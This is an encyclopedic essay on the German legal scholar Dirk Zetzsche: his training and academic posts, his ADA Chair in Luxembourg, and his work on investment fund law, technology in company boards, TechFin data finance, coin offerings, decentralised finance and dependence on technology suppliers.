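# Dirk A. Zetzsche: his career and his work on corporate law, financial law and artificial intelligence

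## Legal training, academic posts and the chair in Luxembourg

Dirk Andreas Zetzsche is a German legal scholar who works on companies, investment funds and financial regulation (the rules that public authorities make and enforce for banks, funds, insurers and other firms that handle people's money). Since March 2016 he has held the ADA Chair in Financial Law (Inclusive Finance) at the University of Luxembourg. Inclusive finance means efforts to give people and small firms access to good financial services that they actually use. Zetzsche also writes about FinTech (the use of new technology to provide financial services) and artificial intelligence in finance, mostly with the financial lawyers Ross Buckley and Douglas Arner.

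His background in fund and company law is relevant to AI. Debates about regulating AI are often about who should answer for harm that nobody intended. Fund law has long dealt with a similar question, because investors give their money to a manager whose daily decisions they cannot watch and often could not judge. Shareholders are in much the same position with company directors. The law usually responds by placing duties on identifiable people and requiring them to disclose what they do. Zetzsche and his co-authors apply this approach to AI, arguing that a financial firm should have named managers who answer for its systems. It is unclear how well the approach transfers, since software, unlike a fund manager, cannot be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

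### Training in Düsseldorf and Toronto

German lawyers qualify through two State examinations. They take the first at the end of university study and the second after about two years of practical training in courts, a prosecutor's office, public administration and law firms. Passing the second allows them to work as judges or advocates. Law professors also need a doctorate and, traditionally, the Habilitation, a second major thesis that a faculty examines before certifying that someone may teach a subject independently.

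Zetzsche did nearly all of his legal training at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf. According to the CV that the University of Luxembourg publishes, he began studying law there in 1994, passed the first examination with honours in 1999 and completed a doctorate in 2004. His thesis, on shareholder information in public corporations, earned the highest distinction, summa cum laude. His oral defence dealt with the method of law and economics, which studies legal rules through the incentives and costs they create. One of his two supervisors, Ulrich Noack, held the faculty's chair in civil, commercial and business law. The other was Gerd Krieger, whom Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf (2011) listed in a course catalogue as an honorary professor based at Hengeler Mueller, a large German law firm.

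In August 2003, before finishing his doctorate, Zetzsche began a year at the University of Toronto, where he took an LL.M., a master's degree for people who already have a law degree. His thesis there compared explicit and implicit systems of corporate control. He then did his practical legal training in Düsseldorf from November 2004 to December 2006. During this period he worked in a commercial chamber of the court, in the prosecution department for organised crime, at Hengeler Mueller and at Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt in Toronto. *Professor Dirk Andreas Zetzsche*, a biography from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a network of researchers, describes him as a "lawyer" at both firms. The more detailed Luxembourg CV places both stays within the training period, so they were probably trainee placements.

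Zetzsche worked on his Habilitation, on the principles of collective investment, from September 2004 to February 2012. Noack supervised again, this time with Christian Kersting. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Prof. Dr. Christian Kersting LL.M. (Yale)*, Kersting passed the first examination in 1997 and finished his own Habilitation nine years later, in 2006, having moved from Bonn to Yale to Munich. Zetzsche took thirteen years between the same two stages and stayed with the same faculty and principal supervisor throughout. He spent much of that time on other things, as he began the second thesis two months before his practical training and was already teaching in another country when he finished it.

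### From Düsseldorf to Liechtenstein

During these years Zetzsche was an assistant professor in Düsseldorf and executive manager of the law faculty's Center for Business and Corporate Law. *Prof. Dirk A. Zetzsche*, a biography from about 2022 by the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that he also headed Düsseldorf Law School, which is the Düsseldorf law faculty's graduate unit, not the faculty itself.

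It is unclear when he gave up the manager's job. The 2011 Düsseldorf catalogue lists an institute of company law, accounting and tax, which is probably the same centre under its German name, and by then someone else was managing it. The institute's seven directors included Noack, Kersting, Krieger and Ulrich Seibert, who ran the company law unit at the Federal Ministry of Justice. Its manager would therefore have dealt with people who drafted and practised company law as well as those who taught it. Zetzsche returned as a non-executive director in August 2012 and, according to the Luxembourg CV, still holds that position.

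His first chair was the Propter Homines Chair for Banking and Securities Law at the University of Liechtenstein in Vaduz, named after the foundation that funded it. Sources disagree about when he started. The University of Luxembourg dates the post from January 2010, whereas ECGI and CUHK Law both give 2011. The University of Liechtenstein has published both years for the founding of the chair itself, 2010 in *Professorship of Banking and Financial Market Law* and 2011 in *Deutsches Aktieninstitut awards university prize to a professor* (2013).

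The University of Zurich opened a centre for the law of Liechtenstein in November 2011. The university's programme for the day, *Rechtsreform und Zukunft des Finanzplatzes Liechtenstein* (2011), lists Zetzsche as a "Vertretungsprofessor", an acting professor who does the work of a chair without yet holding it. He had not yet completed his Habilitation. Most likely, he began work in Vaduz in January 2010, served as acting professor for a time, and became the regular holder of the chair some time after November 2011. That would explain why a CV and a short biography could date his post from different years, though it does not prove that 2010 is right and 2011 wrong.

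The job put him close to lawmaking. Liechtenstein belongs to the European Economic Area and has to turn EU financial directives into national law, a lot of work for a country that then had fewer than 40,000 people. At the Zurich event Zetzsche spoke about the country's new investment fund statute of June 2011. He also took part in the government and university's work on a preliminary draft to implement the EU directive on managers of alternative investment funds, which include hedge funds and private equity funds. The University of Liechtenstein's *Innovation prize for finance goes to Dirk Zetzsche* calls his role in that draft "important" but does not describe what he wrote. The chair also ran regular events for the local industry, including a fund conference and a banking law forum.

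### The ADA Chair

ADA (Appui au Développement Autonome) is a Luxembourg non-governmental organisation that supports microfinance, which provides small loans, savings accounts and similar services to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. ADA and the University of Luxembourg founded the chair in 2014. According to an early notice from the European Microfinance Platform (e-MFP), they expected to recruit a holder before the end of 2015. Zetzsche took up the post on 1 March 2016.

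According to ADA's *University of Luxembourg*, half of all microfinance funds are legally based in Luxembourg, which helps explain why a development organisation would want a professor of financial law there. Money on its way to a small lender in Africa or Asia may pass through a Luxembourg fund, which is governed by Luxembourg and EU law. ADA adds that the rules in developing countries have to keep up with new kinds of provider, such as money transfer companies, mobile phone operators and FinTech firms. The role of funds in microfinance also makes a specialist in investment funds a less surprising choice than the chair's title might suggest.

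The chair's research covers investment funds, financial technology and sustainable finance, with a common focus on the needs of developing countries. In an interview for the University of Luxembourg's *Renewed* (2026), Zetzsche said that half of the people who had no access to finance in 2011 have it today, which leaves 1.3 billion without it. Access does not ensure that people use a service or that the service is good, so the chair treats access, use and quality as separate things to measure.

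ADA and the Luxembourg ministry responsible for foreign affairs and development cooperation fund the chair, and ADA's earlier description of it names the law faculty as a third sponsor. In February 2026 the sponsors extended their support until 2030. The new agreement, the third so far, sets three research themes: how to measure financial inclusion and its effects, how to regulate sustainable and impact finance, and how to regulate new financial technology, including AI. Zetzsche said in the same interview that the funding allows the chair to be "selective and impartial". He also listed benefits to Luxembourg, including a better reputation as a centre for inclusive finance. Nothing in the interview suggests that the sponsors steer the results, but Luxembourg hosts so many of these funds that it has an interest in what the chair writes about regulating them.

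The chair's main teaching project is the Certificate in Law and Regulation of Inclusive Finance, a two-week course held in Luxembourg each January. The first course ended in January 2017 with 22 graduates. Chronicle.lu reported in *Certificates in Law and Regulation of Inclusive Finance Course Awarded* that participants included staff of regulators and microfinance institutions and came from Luxembourg, Belgium and twelve countries outside Europe. They studied supervision, law and ethics, investment vehicles and banking law. Fees from those who could pay covered part of the scholarships for those who could not. The European Investment Bank, the Luxembourg financial supervisor and the law firm Arendt & Medernach supported the course.

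It now takes up to 30 people a year. By March 2026 the University of Luxembourg had counted 250 participants from over 40 countries, while ADA reports 234 from 45 countries. Either total is consistent with ten years of classes of 20 to 30.

The University of Luxembourg's *ADA Chair in Financial Law (Inclusive Finance)* describes the post as "the world's only Chair in law of inclusive finance". That may be true of the exact title, but the claim is hard to check because scholars elsewhere can study the same subject under another name. The same page credits the chair with 400 publications, whereas the announcement of March 2026 gives a figure of more than 250 since 2014. Perhaps the larger figure includes work from before the chair existed. ADA's count is the most informative because it separates out peer-reviewed academic articles, which make up 79 of the 249 publications since 2015.

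The University of Luxembourg credits the chair with helping to improve financial regulation in 62 countries and at 40 international organisations. It does not name the countries, and its examples are mostly speeches and contributions to policy projects. The research could plausibly affect regulation, since Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner have written reports, including one on FinTech and another on green finance, with the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, whose members are more than 90 central banks and regulators in developing countries. But a regulator can read a report or host its author without changing anything. Showing influence on the law would require tracing a particular rule to a particular recommendation, which the university's count of countries does not do.

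### Public and advisory roles

Zetzsche has run the University of Luxembourg's Department of Law as well as his chair. He replaced Herwig Hofmann as head in November 2024, when the university announced the appointment in *Prof. Dirk Zetzsche announced as new Head of Law* (2024). The chair's undated staff page lists him as "Head of DL", apparently short for Department of Law.

He is also co-principal investigator of Luxembourg's national centre of excellence for research on financial technologies, which brings together lawyers, finance scholars and computer scientists. The chair's share of the work includes the registration of investment funds, the regulation of crypto-assets, the fairness of online banking and the role of AI in finance, according to the University of Luxembourg's *Research at the ADA Chair*.

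Zetzsche took on three advisory roles in the summer of 2024. In July he joined a consultative working group on investment management at the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's supervisor for securities markets. According to the University of Luxembourg's *Professor Dirk Zetzsche appointed to ESMA’s consultative working group* (2024), he had answered an open call, and membership comes up for renewal every three years. The university's *Prof. Dirk A. Zetzsche joins IMF and ESRB advisory groups* (2024) describes two more nominations, which he accepted in August. One was to the expert group for the International Monetary Fund's Financial Access Survey, which collects data on who has access to financial services. The group advises on the survey's coverage and methods, and was then looking for better ways to measure the gap between men and women. The other was to a task force on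 crypto-assets that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

These seats are advisory and carry no power to make rules. The long lists of institutions in his biographies also call for caution. CUHK Law names the Financial Stability Board, the European Commission and several governments among the bodies he has "advised, and presented to", which could mean anything from a commissioned opinion to a single talk. The university's statement that he ranks among the top ten law scholars in his field "by several metrics" is also vague. CUHK Law mentions one metric, downloads over twelve months from SSRN, an online library of research papers, as of October 2022. Downloads are decent evidence that people look at his papers but weak evidence of what they think of them.

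CUHK Law reports that Zetzsche sits on the boards of investment funds and of the firms that manage them, and GES Mumbai's *Dr. Dirk. A. Zetzsche*, a conference biography, calls him an independent board member of regulated investment companies. Neither source names a company or gives dates, and speakers often supply their own biographies. If the reports are accurate, he has had some of the duties he writes about, which would give him practical knowledge of them and a personal stake in how strict they are.

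## Work on shareholders, investment funds and company boards

An agency problem is the risk that people who manage something for others serve their own interests instead. For example, if a chief executive who owns 1% of a company has it buy a €10 million private jet, she gets all the use of the jet but, as a shareholder, bears only €100,000 of its cost. The other shareholders pay the rest and may never learn whether the company needed a jet.

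Investment funds have the same problem. A manager who earns a percentage of a fund's assets gains from every new investor, even after the fund has grown too big to invest well. The two cases are also connected, because funds own a large share of listed companies. A saver depends on a fund manager, who in turn depends on the directors of the companies in the fund. In *Institutional Investors and Company Law*, a lecture in Liechtenstein, Zetzsche (2011) discussed this connection and criticised the views of an expert group on EU company law.

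### Shareholders' right to know

Zetzsche wrote his doctoral thesis on shareholder information. Shareholders can object to an expense such as a company jet only if they know about it. German companies have to publish reports and answer shareholders' questions at the general meeting, but large investors often learn more because directors also meet them in private. The law requires a company to treat shareholders equally when their circumstances are equal. Years later, in *§ 53a AktG als Informationsnorm?*, Zetzsche (2019) asked whether this duty extends to information. Strict equality would protect small shareholders, but it could end the private talks in which a large fund tells directors to replace the chief executive.

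In Zetzsche's Toronto thesis, explicit control probably means rights that shareholders can use directly, such as votes and lawsuits, while implicit control probably means the pressure that share prices and possible takeovers put on managers. If so, an obvious question is how far one form of control can replace the other. His biographies give the subjects of the two theses but not their conclusions.

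### What investment funds have in common

A fund can be a contract, a trust, a partnership or a company. EU law allows all of these forms except the partnership for UCITS, the standard funds that managers sell to the public (UCITS directive, copy from the advisory firm Rödl & Partner). Two funds may therefore hold the same shares and charge the same fees but give their investors different rights because one is a contract and the other a company.

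In his Habilitation, Zetzsche looked for the principles underlying these forms. In the 1,004-page published version, *Prinzipien der kollektiven Vermögensanlage* ("Principles of Collective Investment"), Zetzsche (2015) compared eight legal systems and concluded that none of the four forms reflects what a fund is. He defines collective investment by four features: people invest money, they do so as a group, their money forms a separate pool, and someone else manages the pool for them. Spreading risk is typical of funds but not part of the definition.

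Most funds also share a division of power that Zetzsche calls the "Anlagedreieck", or investment triangle. The investors supply the money, the manager decides what to buy and sell, and a depositary, usually a bank, holds the assets and checks that the manager follows the law and the fund's rules. The depositary has to refuse if the manager orders a transfer to his private account, but it has to carry out a lawful purchase even if it thinks the purchase is foolish. Zetzsche finds similar arrangements in funds without this kind of depositary. In a fund set up as a company, for example, a supervisory board can do the checking.

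The manager must act in the investors' interest, must not gamble and must avoid risks that bring no extra return. The usual example is putting all the money into one share, since a spread of similar shares offers about the same expected return with smaller swings. Zetzsche bases the manager's liability mainly on conduct and procedure, under what he calls an "investment judgement rule". A manager who researched a purchase properly and had no conflict of interest would not have to compensate investors merely because the price fell.

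His main proposal is to treat a fund as a hybrid of contract and company. German law defines a partnership by the partners' common purpose, and Zetzsche argues that this does not describe investors in a fund, who each only want the manager to invest their money well. He therefore sees the relationship between investor and manager as contractual, even though the assets need the kind of separate organisation that a company provides. It follows that similar duties should apply whichever form the fund's founders chose.

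This would make it harder for founders to choose the legal form with the weakest duties. It would also make the law somewhat less certain, because people choose a legal form partly to know in advance which rules will apply. Zetzsche reduces this problem by separating professional from private investors. Professionals can judge a fund and absorb losses, so they need less protection and can have more freedom to write their own terms.

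He has reservations about regulation, however. In a statement that the University of Liechtenstein published when the thesis won a prize, he said that funds had existed for 500 years on the basis of "the doctrine of the honourable businessman", and called their regulation recent and partly "questionable". His own book gives some reason to doubt this view, because it describes the British fund crisis of 1890 and the boom and bust of American closed-end funds, both of which came before modern fund regulation. He also accepts in the book that ethics alone has limits, and that law has to take its place where the people involved have too little in common.

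The thesis won three prizes. The Hamburg Financial Centre Association awarded it the Finanzkompass 2012, worth €10,000. The University of Liechtenstein's announcement also mentions Zetzsche's work on a draft law, but the association gave the prize for the thesis. In April 2013 Deutsches Aktieninstitut, a lobbying institute for listed companies, banks and investors, gave it first prize among doctoral theses and Habilitations, as the University of Liechtenstein reported. The third prize came from a German foundation for capital market research. A trade association for alternative investments helped pay for the printing. The prizes and this funding are good evidence that practitioners valued the book, though the industry had its own reasons to welcome an author who doubted parts of its regulation.

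Zetzsche also writes in the preface that he became acting professor in Liechtenstein after a research post that covered 2009 and 2010. This suggests that he started later than January 2010, the date on his CV.

### The EU directive on alternative funds

The EU adopted its directive on managers of alternative investment funds in 2011, after the financial crisis. It covers the managers of most funds outside the UCITS rules. In 2012, Zetzsche edited a book on the directive that the University of Liechtenstein called the first work on the subject. He later edited *KAGB* (2022) with Assmann and Wallach, a commentary on the German investment code, which implements the directive.

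The directive's rule against asset stripping extends fund law to payouts by companies that a fund controls. Suppose a private equity fund takes control of a company with net assets of €60 million, of which €50 million are share capital and reserves that the company may not pay out. The fund wants the company to borrow €40 million and pay it out as a dividend, which would cut net assets to €20 million. For 24 months after the takeover, the fund's manager may not support, order or vote for a payout that takes net assets below €50 million. The fund can therefore extract at most €10 million in this way, and only if the company has enough profits to distribute. The rule does not apply to smaller companies.

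The asset-stripping rule protects the company and its creditors from the fund. It does not protect the fund's investors from their manager, since they would gain from the larger dividend. Trouvain accordingly treats the relevant articles as a check on opportunistic shareholders in *Asset Stripping durch Finanzinvestoren*. Zetzsche had asked in *Investment Law as Financial Law* (2012) whether investment law was moving from the governance of funds to the governance of markets and then to the interests of stakeholders. The asset-stripping rule is a fairly clear example of the move to stakeholder interests.

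*CSR, Responsible Investment and the AIFMD* (Zetzsche and Preiner, 2015) dealt with responsible investment under the directive, four years before the EU adopted its regulation on sustainability disclosures. Under that regulation, fund managers have to explain how they take account of sustainability risks, and disclose more if they market a fund as green or socially responsible. In his Habilitation, Zetzsche had described the organisation of a fund as ethically neutral. On that view, a manager has to invest sustainably only if the fund's terms promise it or a specific law requires it.

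### Could technology replace the board?

In 2019 Zetzsche published a working paper on company boards with Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law at Oxford. In the final version, *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), they coined the term CorpTech for four technologies when companies use them in their own governance: AI, data analytics, distributed ledgers (shared records that many computers keep in step) and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). Boards of directors monitor managers and mediate between them and the shareholders. Some scholars expect CorpTech to make both jobs unnecessary.

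Those scholars have a serious case, starting with the failures of human boards. The American bank Wells Fargo admitted opening about 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge, a scandal that had cost it over $4.5 billion by the time Enriques and Zetzsche wrote. David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, argues that companies could record their transactions on a public ledger as they happen. Anyone could then draw up a company's financial statements at any time, without relying on managers or auditors. Anne Lafarre and Christoph Van der Elst add that the technology could make meetings and votes easy enough to justify a new division of power between shareholders and boards.

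Assaf Hamdani and colleagues go further and suggest that algorithms may become better than people, on average, at governance decisions, because they process more information and have no biases or side interests. There is some evidence for this. Isil Erel and colleagues used machine learning to predict directors' performance and concluded that it could help companies choose directors. Shareholders who had full information, could vote at almost no cost and could consult an algorithm at any time would have much less need for a board that meets a few times a year.

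Enriques and Zetzsche reply that this compares a perfect future machine with today's fallible directors. They call the mistake the tech nirvana fallacy, after the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised a "nirvana approach" that judged real institutions against ideal ones. They concede that a machine would only have to do better than people, so the right comparison is between technology alone and a board that uses technology. In the working paper's abstract, Enriques and Zetzsche attributed to their opponents the view that CorpTech could solve "all" governance problems, but they softened this to "a number of" them in the journal version.

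The reply next discusses the limits of data. Software learns from past data, which may be a poor guide to the future. Developers have trained many compliance tools on about half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Enron was unusually badly run, so a tool that learned to recognise misconduct there may miss it elsewhere. Ledgers make a record hard to alter but do not ensure that it is true. Companies also keep some information private. Apple refused to release sales figures for its watch, which investors wanted, because competitors could have used them too.

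Enriques and Zetzsche also doubted that a program could settle questions of judgment by rule. No contract can cover every future event, and companies deliberately leave many decisions open. For example, whether to dismiss an executive after a compliance failure depends on the facts, on how staff and the public will react, and on what the company wants to stand for.

Their most important objection is about conflicts of interest. Somebody has to select the software, instruct its developers and decide which data it receives. In most companies the head of technology reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. Suppliers know who the buyer is and will design a product the buyer likes.

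In *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Enriques and Zetzsche conclude that agency problems "cannot be coded away". For example, a chief executive might choose between two programs that recommend her pay by comparing her company with similar ones. One uses a fixed group of twenty companies of the same size, where the median pay is €4 million. The other lets the customer define the group, and adding a few larger companies can raise the median to €7 million. Both programs calculate correctly, but she has the second one installed, and the board receives a report recommending €7 million. Directors who would have questioned a request from her may trust the same figure when it comes from a machine.

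### Testing the reply

The argument is weaker if independent directors choose the software, since they have less reason to want inflated pay for the chief executive. But they still depend on management for information and have interests of their own, such as keeping their seats. Enriques and Zetzsche recommend a technology committee that oversees negotiations with suppliers, reviews the design of important algorithms and perhaps has a say on the pay of the company's own programmers. The committee would not take over the choice of software entirely, because that could slow the company down. Listed companies would have to disclose these arrangements. Enriques and Zetzsche reject state licensing, partly because a learning system keeps changing after it is tested, and think that publishing the code would reveal little without the company's data.

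Giving shareholders the choice raises an incentive problem. Suppose an index fund owns 5% of a company and spends €1 million on finding better pay software, which raises the company's value by €10 million. The fund's investors gain €500,000, half of what it spent. Rival funds with the same holding gain the same amount without spending anything. Technology could bring the cost of the research below €500,000, but the rivals would still have a larger net gain, and index funds compete largely on cost.

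Even a person with no conflict of interest who chooses the software has to decide what it should aim for. Bruner (2020) argues in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation* that decisions about such technology need a view of corporate purpose that comes from outside the technology. A pay system can reward a higher share price, long-term survival or good treatment of staff, and better engineering will not settle which matters most.

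More capable AI is a harder test, and it has already made much of the technical part of the reply out of date. In 2020, Zetzsche and Enriques's example of a machine managing a social interaction was Google's assistant making a barber's appointment. Language models now interpret vague instructions, reason about law and ethics, and negotiate in ordinary language. Zetzsche presented the thesis again in slides on *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, his work with Enriques. The slides, posted in 2025, still described AI as "(for now?) stupid", a description that no longer fits.

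The argument about conflicts of interest, however, does not depend on the software being limited. Zetzsche and Enriques point out in the slides that a self-interested executive with a more capable pay program will find better ways to overpay herself, and that the result may look objective or inevitable. They also see a catch-22 in trying to solve this with incentives. A company that already knew how to give executives the right incentives to choose pay software that does not favor them would not need the software.

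Software can inherit the conflicts of interest of the people who buy it, but the argument does not show that it will be as conflicted as a human board. One chief executive would struggle to influence a standard product that thousands of companies use. Enriques and Zetzsche answer that most useful governance software has to be tailored to the company, with management's help, and that a few suppliers will probably dominate the market. Their answer is a prediction, and general-purpose AI models make it less certain because they need less custom code than the programs of 2020. But whoever writes these models' instructions and supplies their data still has a good deal of influence.

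Enriques and Zetzsche accept that technology may one day control managers better than people can. They add that governance problems may disappear only when humans give up control of companies to machines, and that humans will then have "more pressing issues to worry about". Governance problems might persist even then, because shareholders would still need to know whether a system outside human control was serving their interests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, whom Enriques and Zetzsche cite, see a parallel between incomplete contracts and robots with badly specified goals. If they are right, replacing human managers with a machine would leave the agency problem in place, with the machine as the agent.

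## The collaboration with Ross Buckley and Douglas Arner on financial technology

Since 2017 Zetzsche, Ross Buckley and Douglas Arner have studied companies and computer programs that shape finance without holding or investing other people's money, at least at first. Financial law mostly regulates firms that do one or the other. An online marketplace can influence which shops get a loan without lending anything itself, and a program can match borrowers with lenders without a bank. In much of their joint work, they try to identify who has control in such cases and what the law should require of them.

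Buckley is a professor at UNSW Sydney who works on international finance law and new technology. Arner has long been Kerry Holdings Professor in Law at the University of Hong Kong, and in March 2026 the University of Luxembourg also listed him at Cambridge and at Queen Mary University of London. Their earliest joint paper with Zetzsche appears to be *From Fintech to Techfin the Regulatory Challenges of Data-Driven Finance*, a working paper dated 29 April 2017. The fourth author was Janos Barberis, who had founded a programme for FinTech start-ups.

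The footnotes of the published version give some idea of what each brought. Arner, Barberis and Buckley had already written a history of FinTech together. Arner and Buckley had studied digital finance in China, and Buckley had worked on mobile money in Malawi. Zetzsche knew European fund law, where a manager's need for a licence depends partly on whether assets are pooled. But according to the university's record of the article (Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues, 2018), they all contributed equally, so it would be a mistake to credit particular ideas to one of them.

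Zetzsche's work on technology has been cited more than his work on companies. Exaly's citation count, *Dirk A Zetzsche* (2024), ranks nine papers on FinTech and related subjects above his most cited paper on company law, though the count is incomplete and omits his book on collective investment.

### From collecting data to lending money

A TechFin is a technology or retail company that uses its large store of customer data to enter finance. Buckley (2017), in *From FinTech to TechFin*, a lecture in Luxembourg, explained that whoever knows most about you can best price your loan or insurance. That used to be your bank, but a bank considering a loan to an online shop sees mainly the money moving through the shop's account. The marketplace where the shop sells its goods also knows how many customers return them, and can tell whether a payment is sales income or a loan from someone else.

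In the full article, *From FinTech to TechFin*, Zetzsche and colleagues describe three stages. First, the company supplies data, or conclusions drawn from it, to banks and other financial firms. It then uses the data to make its own decisions, such as which small sellers on its site to lend to. Finally, it competes openly with banks, either by providing the whole service or by keeping the customers while licensed firms do the work in the background.

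Financial law usually begins to apply late in this process. A company generally needs a licence if it takes customers' money onto its own balance sheet, pools their assets or has discretion over their money. A company that only supplies data does none of these things. It may also escape the rules on soliciting customers, because customers approach it themselves. Most TechFins reach the second stage before they apply for any licence, and in some countries they can already be lending to consumers or small firms by then. Even when a company sets up a licensed subsidiary, the supervisor may see very little of the data and software the subsidiary depends on.

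The change can be fast. Alipay, the payment company linked to the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, launched a fund called Yu'e Bao in June 2013. Customers could use it to earn interest on money left in their Alipay accounts. A year later it had 100 million investors, and in April 2017 it became the world's largest money market fund, with $165 billion.

Better data could help people whom banks turn away, since an automated loan costs about the same to arrange whatever its size. It could also harm people who have no way to object. Zetzsche and colleagues imagine a lender whose data show that people who buy choke chains for dogs are less likely to repay loans. A housemaid who buys one for her employer's dog would then pay more for credit, while the employer would not. A licensed lender has to explain its terms and give customers somewhere to complain, but an unlicensed data company may not have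 to do either.

Zetzsche and colleagues reject several simpler remedies. Making the bank and the TechFin jointly liable would achieve little, because poor people rarely sue. Giving everyone access to the data would not correct a misleading algorithm, and requiring a licence from everyone who analyses data would stifle useful services.

They propose instead that companies should need authorisation to gather and analyse data for financial services, with an exemption for small ones. A company would first have to report what data it collects, where its customers are and which financial firms receive the data. If it refused, regulators could ban it from using data from their country. Once a company became too large to ignore, regulators could also inspect its algorithms for unsound methods and unlawful discrimination.

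The strictest rules would apply to companies that create systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads until a whole market or financial system breaks down. If a major bank relied on a TechFin for data, the bank might have to use other sources as well. This would not work if the bank relied on the TechFin for customers, because ending the relationship would mean losing them. The TechFin would then have to separate its financial business, hold capital for it and pass the kind of "fit and proper" test required of a new bank chief executive.

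The size thresholds are the weakest part of the proposal. Zetzsche and colleagues suggest exempting a company with up to 25,000 data points on each of 400,000 people, or 10 billion in all, and admit that the 25,000 figure is arbitrary. Their conclusion mentions a different test, 1% to 5% of the population. They would treat the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area as one market, where 1% is more than four million people, over ten times the 400,000 in the first test. Counting data points is also questionable, because a lender may learn more about a borrower from one record of unpaid rent than from a thousand records of films watched.

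Regulation may also speed up the change it is supposed to control. *The Future of Data Driven Finance*, a later work on Europe by Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, argues that digital finance needs RegTech, technology used to comply with regulation or to supervise compliance. RegTech in turn produces more digital data, which makes finance more attractive to companies good at analysing data.

### Coin offerings and their white papers

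In an initial coin offering, a project raises money by selling digital tokens, which might give buyers the use of a future service, a share of the project's income or units of a new currency. Sellers usually describe the project in a white paper. Near the height of the boom, Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner (2017) summarised a first version of their study of these offerings in *The ICO Gold Rush*. For the final version, published under the same title, Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues (2019) collected 1,042 white papers from thirty websites, covering about a fifth of all offerings made by then.

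Only a third of the white papers named the issuer and gave its country and address, and more than a fifth contained no information about the issuer. Over 96% did not explain whether the organisers would pool the buyers' money or keep it separate, and no outside auditor had certified the facts in any of them. Early buyers had often known the developers personally and had less need of such information, but sellers kept leaving it out when they began to raise millions from strangers.

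Sellers also had a reason to label their tokens "utility" tokens, which give access to a service and usually attract the least financial regulation. On one listing site, 96% of offerings carried that label. When Zetzsche and colleagues classified the tokens in their own sample by function, 45% were utility tokens. The samples were different, so mislabelling may not explain the whole gap.

Zetzsche and colleagues concluded that many buyers could not have made a rational decision, but they opposed a general ban because innovative young firms have trouble raising money in other ways. They wanted all issuers to disclose who they were, what rights buyers had and what would happen to the money. They also wanted regulators to apply existing financial law to tokens that work like investments. Regulators' warnings alone had not been enough, as more large offerings came to market after the warnings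 than before.

The study is good evidence of how little the white papers disclosed, but buyers could sometimes find more on a project's website. It gives two figures, 31% and 57.68%, for the share of white papers with no information about the people behind the offering, and doesn't explain the difference. Its estimate that offerings had raised over $50 billion is much less reliable. Of that total, $24.45 billion was confirmed in one database. To get the rest, Zetzsche and colleagues assumed that half of the offerings with missing data had failed and that the others had raised an average amount, an approach they call "utterly arbitrary".

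In 2023 the EU adopted the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which Zetzsche had written about when it was a proposal. It requires most issuers who offer tokens to the public to publish a white paper that identifies them and explains buyers' rights. The study had recommended something similar, though this does not show that it influenced the law.

### Who answers for decentralised finance?

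In decentralised finance, or DeFi, programs on a shared ledger carry out loans and trades, and there may be no company in charge. In *Decentralized Finance*, Zetzsche, Arner and Buckley (2020) accept that this can weaken accountability, because financial supervisors normally act through an intermediary such as a bank or exchange. But they expect control to become concentrated again in another part of the process. In a later version, the book chapter *Decentralised Finance and Embedded Regulation*, they add that this part may be "less regulated, less visible, and less transparent".

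For example, a lending program might have no owner but take all its prices from one data supplier. If the supplier reported a false fall in prices, the program could sell the collateral of thousands of borrowers. Zetzsche and colleagues want supervisors to focus on such points of control. They also suggest "embedded regulation", or building legal rules into the programs. A program could, say, refuse any loan above a legal limit.

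The best objection is that some programs run without anyone in charge. If nobody can change a program, a regulator has nobody to give orders to, and it seems unfair to blame a developer for software she no longer controls. A paper on the subject, as summarised by the news site Ledger Insights, argues that the only rational approach to genuine DeFi is to regulate the places where people enter and leave it, such as exchanges that turn ordinary money into crypto-assets and back. It also calls on regulators to recognise that DeFi could make finance more transparent and avoid some risks of the traditional system.

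The strength of this objection depends on how many programs are truly decentralised. *Regulating DeFi Platforms* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues, much as Zetzsche, Arner and Buckley do, for building safeguards into platforms and holding accountable the people who build, run, govern and maintain them. It calls full decentralisation "often illusory" and gives the example of Rook DAO, an organisation whose token holders made decisions by voting. Rules for exchanges would not have stopped the insiders who, the post reports, gained enough votes in 2023 to dissolve the organisation, liquidated its $44 million treasury and paid themselves $25 million.

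Defenders of DeFi could fairly reply that Rook was never decentralised. Both sides might then agree to regulate projects like Rook and disagree only about programs that nobody controls. But ordinary users often cannot tell in advance which kind they are using. Villanueva Collao (2025), in *Bringing Accountability Back to Decentralized Finance*, considers intermediaries of some kind inevitable. If so, the defenders' objection to regulation would apply to few programs.

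With embedded regulation, somebody must be able to update the rules in a program when laws change, and that person then has the kind of control that decentralisation was supposed to remove. Otherwise, the program will keep applying the old law. MiCA does not solve this problem because it excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, and supervisors still have to decide which services those are.

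### Dependence on a few suppliers

In 2020 Zetzsche, Buckley, Arner and other co-authors published two papers that deal more directly with concentration. *Digital Finance Platforms* is about platforms that connect many customers and financial firms. Each new user can make a platform more useful to the others, so a few platforms may end up with most of the market. *TechRisk* is about the dangers technology brings to finance, including many firms' dependence on the same suppliers.

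Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues had already raised the second problem in *How to Regulate TechFins and Data-Based Finance* (2017), where they called for additional restrictions on TechFins that provide infrastructure essential to financial markets, such as cloud computing. They mentioned a failure at an Amazon data centre that took down Netflix and the US securities regulator's website.

Dependence of this kind is easy to miss because it can make each firm safer. If ten banks run their own computers, and each bank's computers fail one day in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is practically zero. If they all move to a cloud service that fails one day in a thousand, each bank fails a tenth as often, but all ten fail at once about every three years. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see only the improvement. The EU's Digital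 Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, addresses this by giving EU authorities direct oversight of critical technology suppliers.

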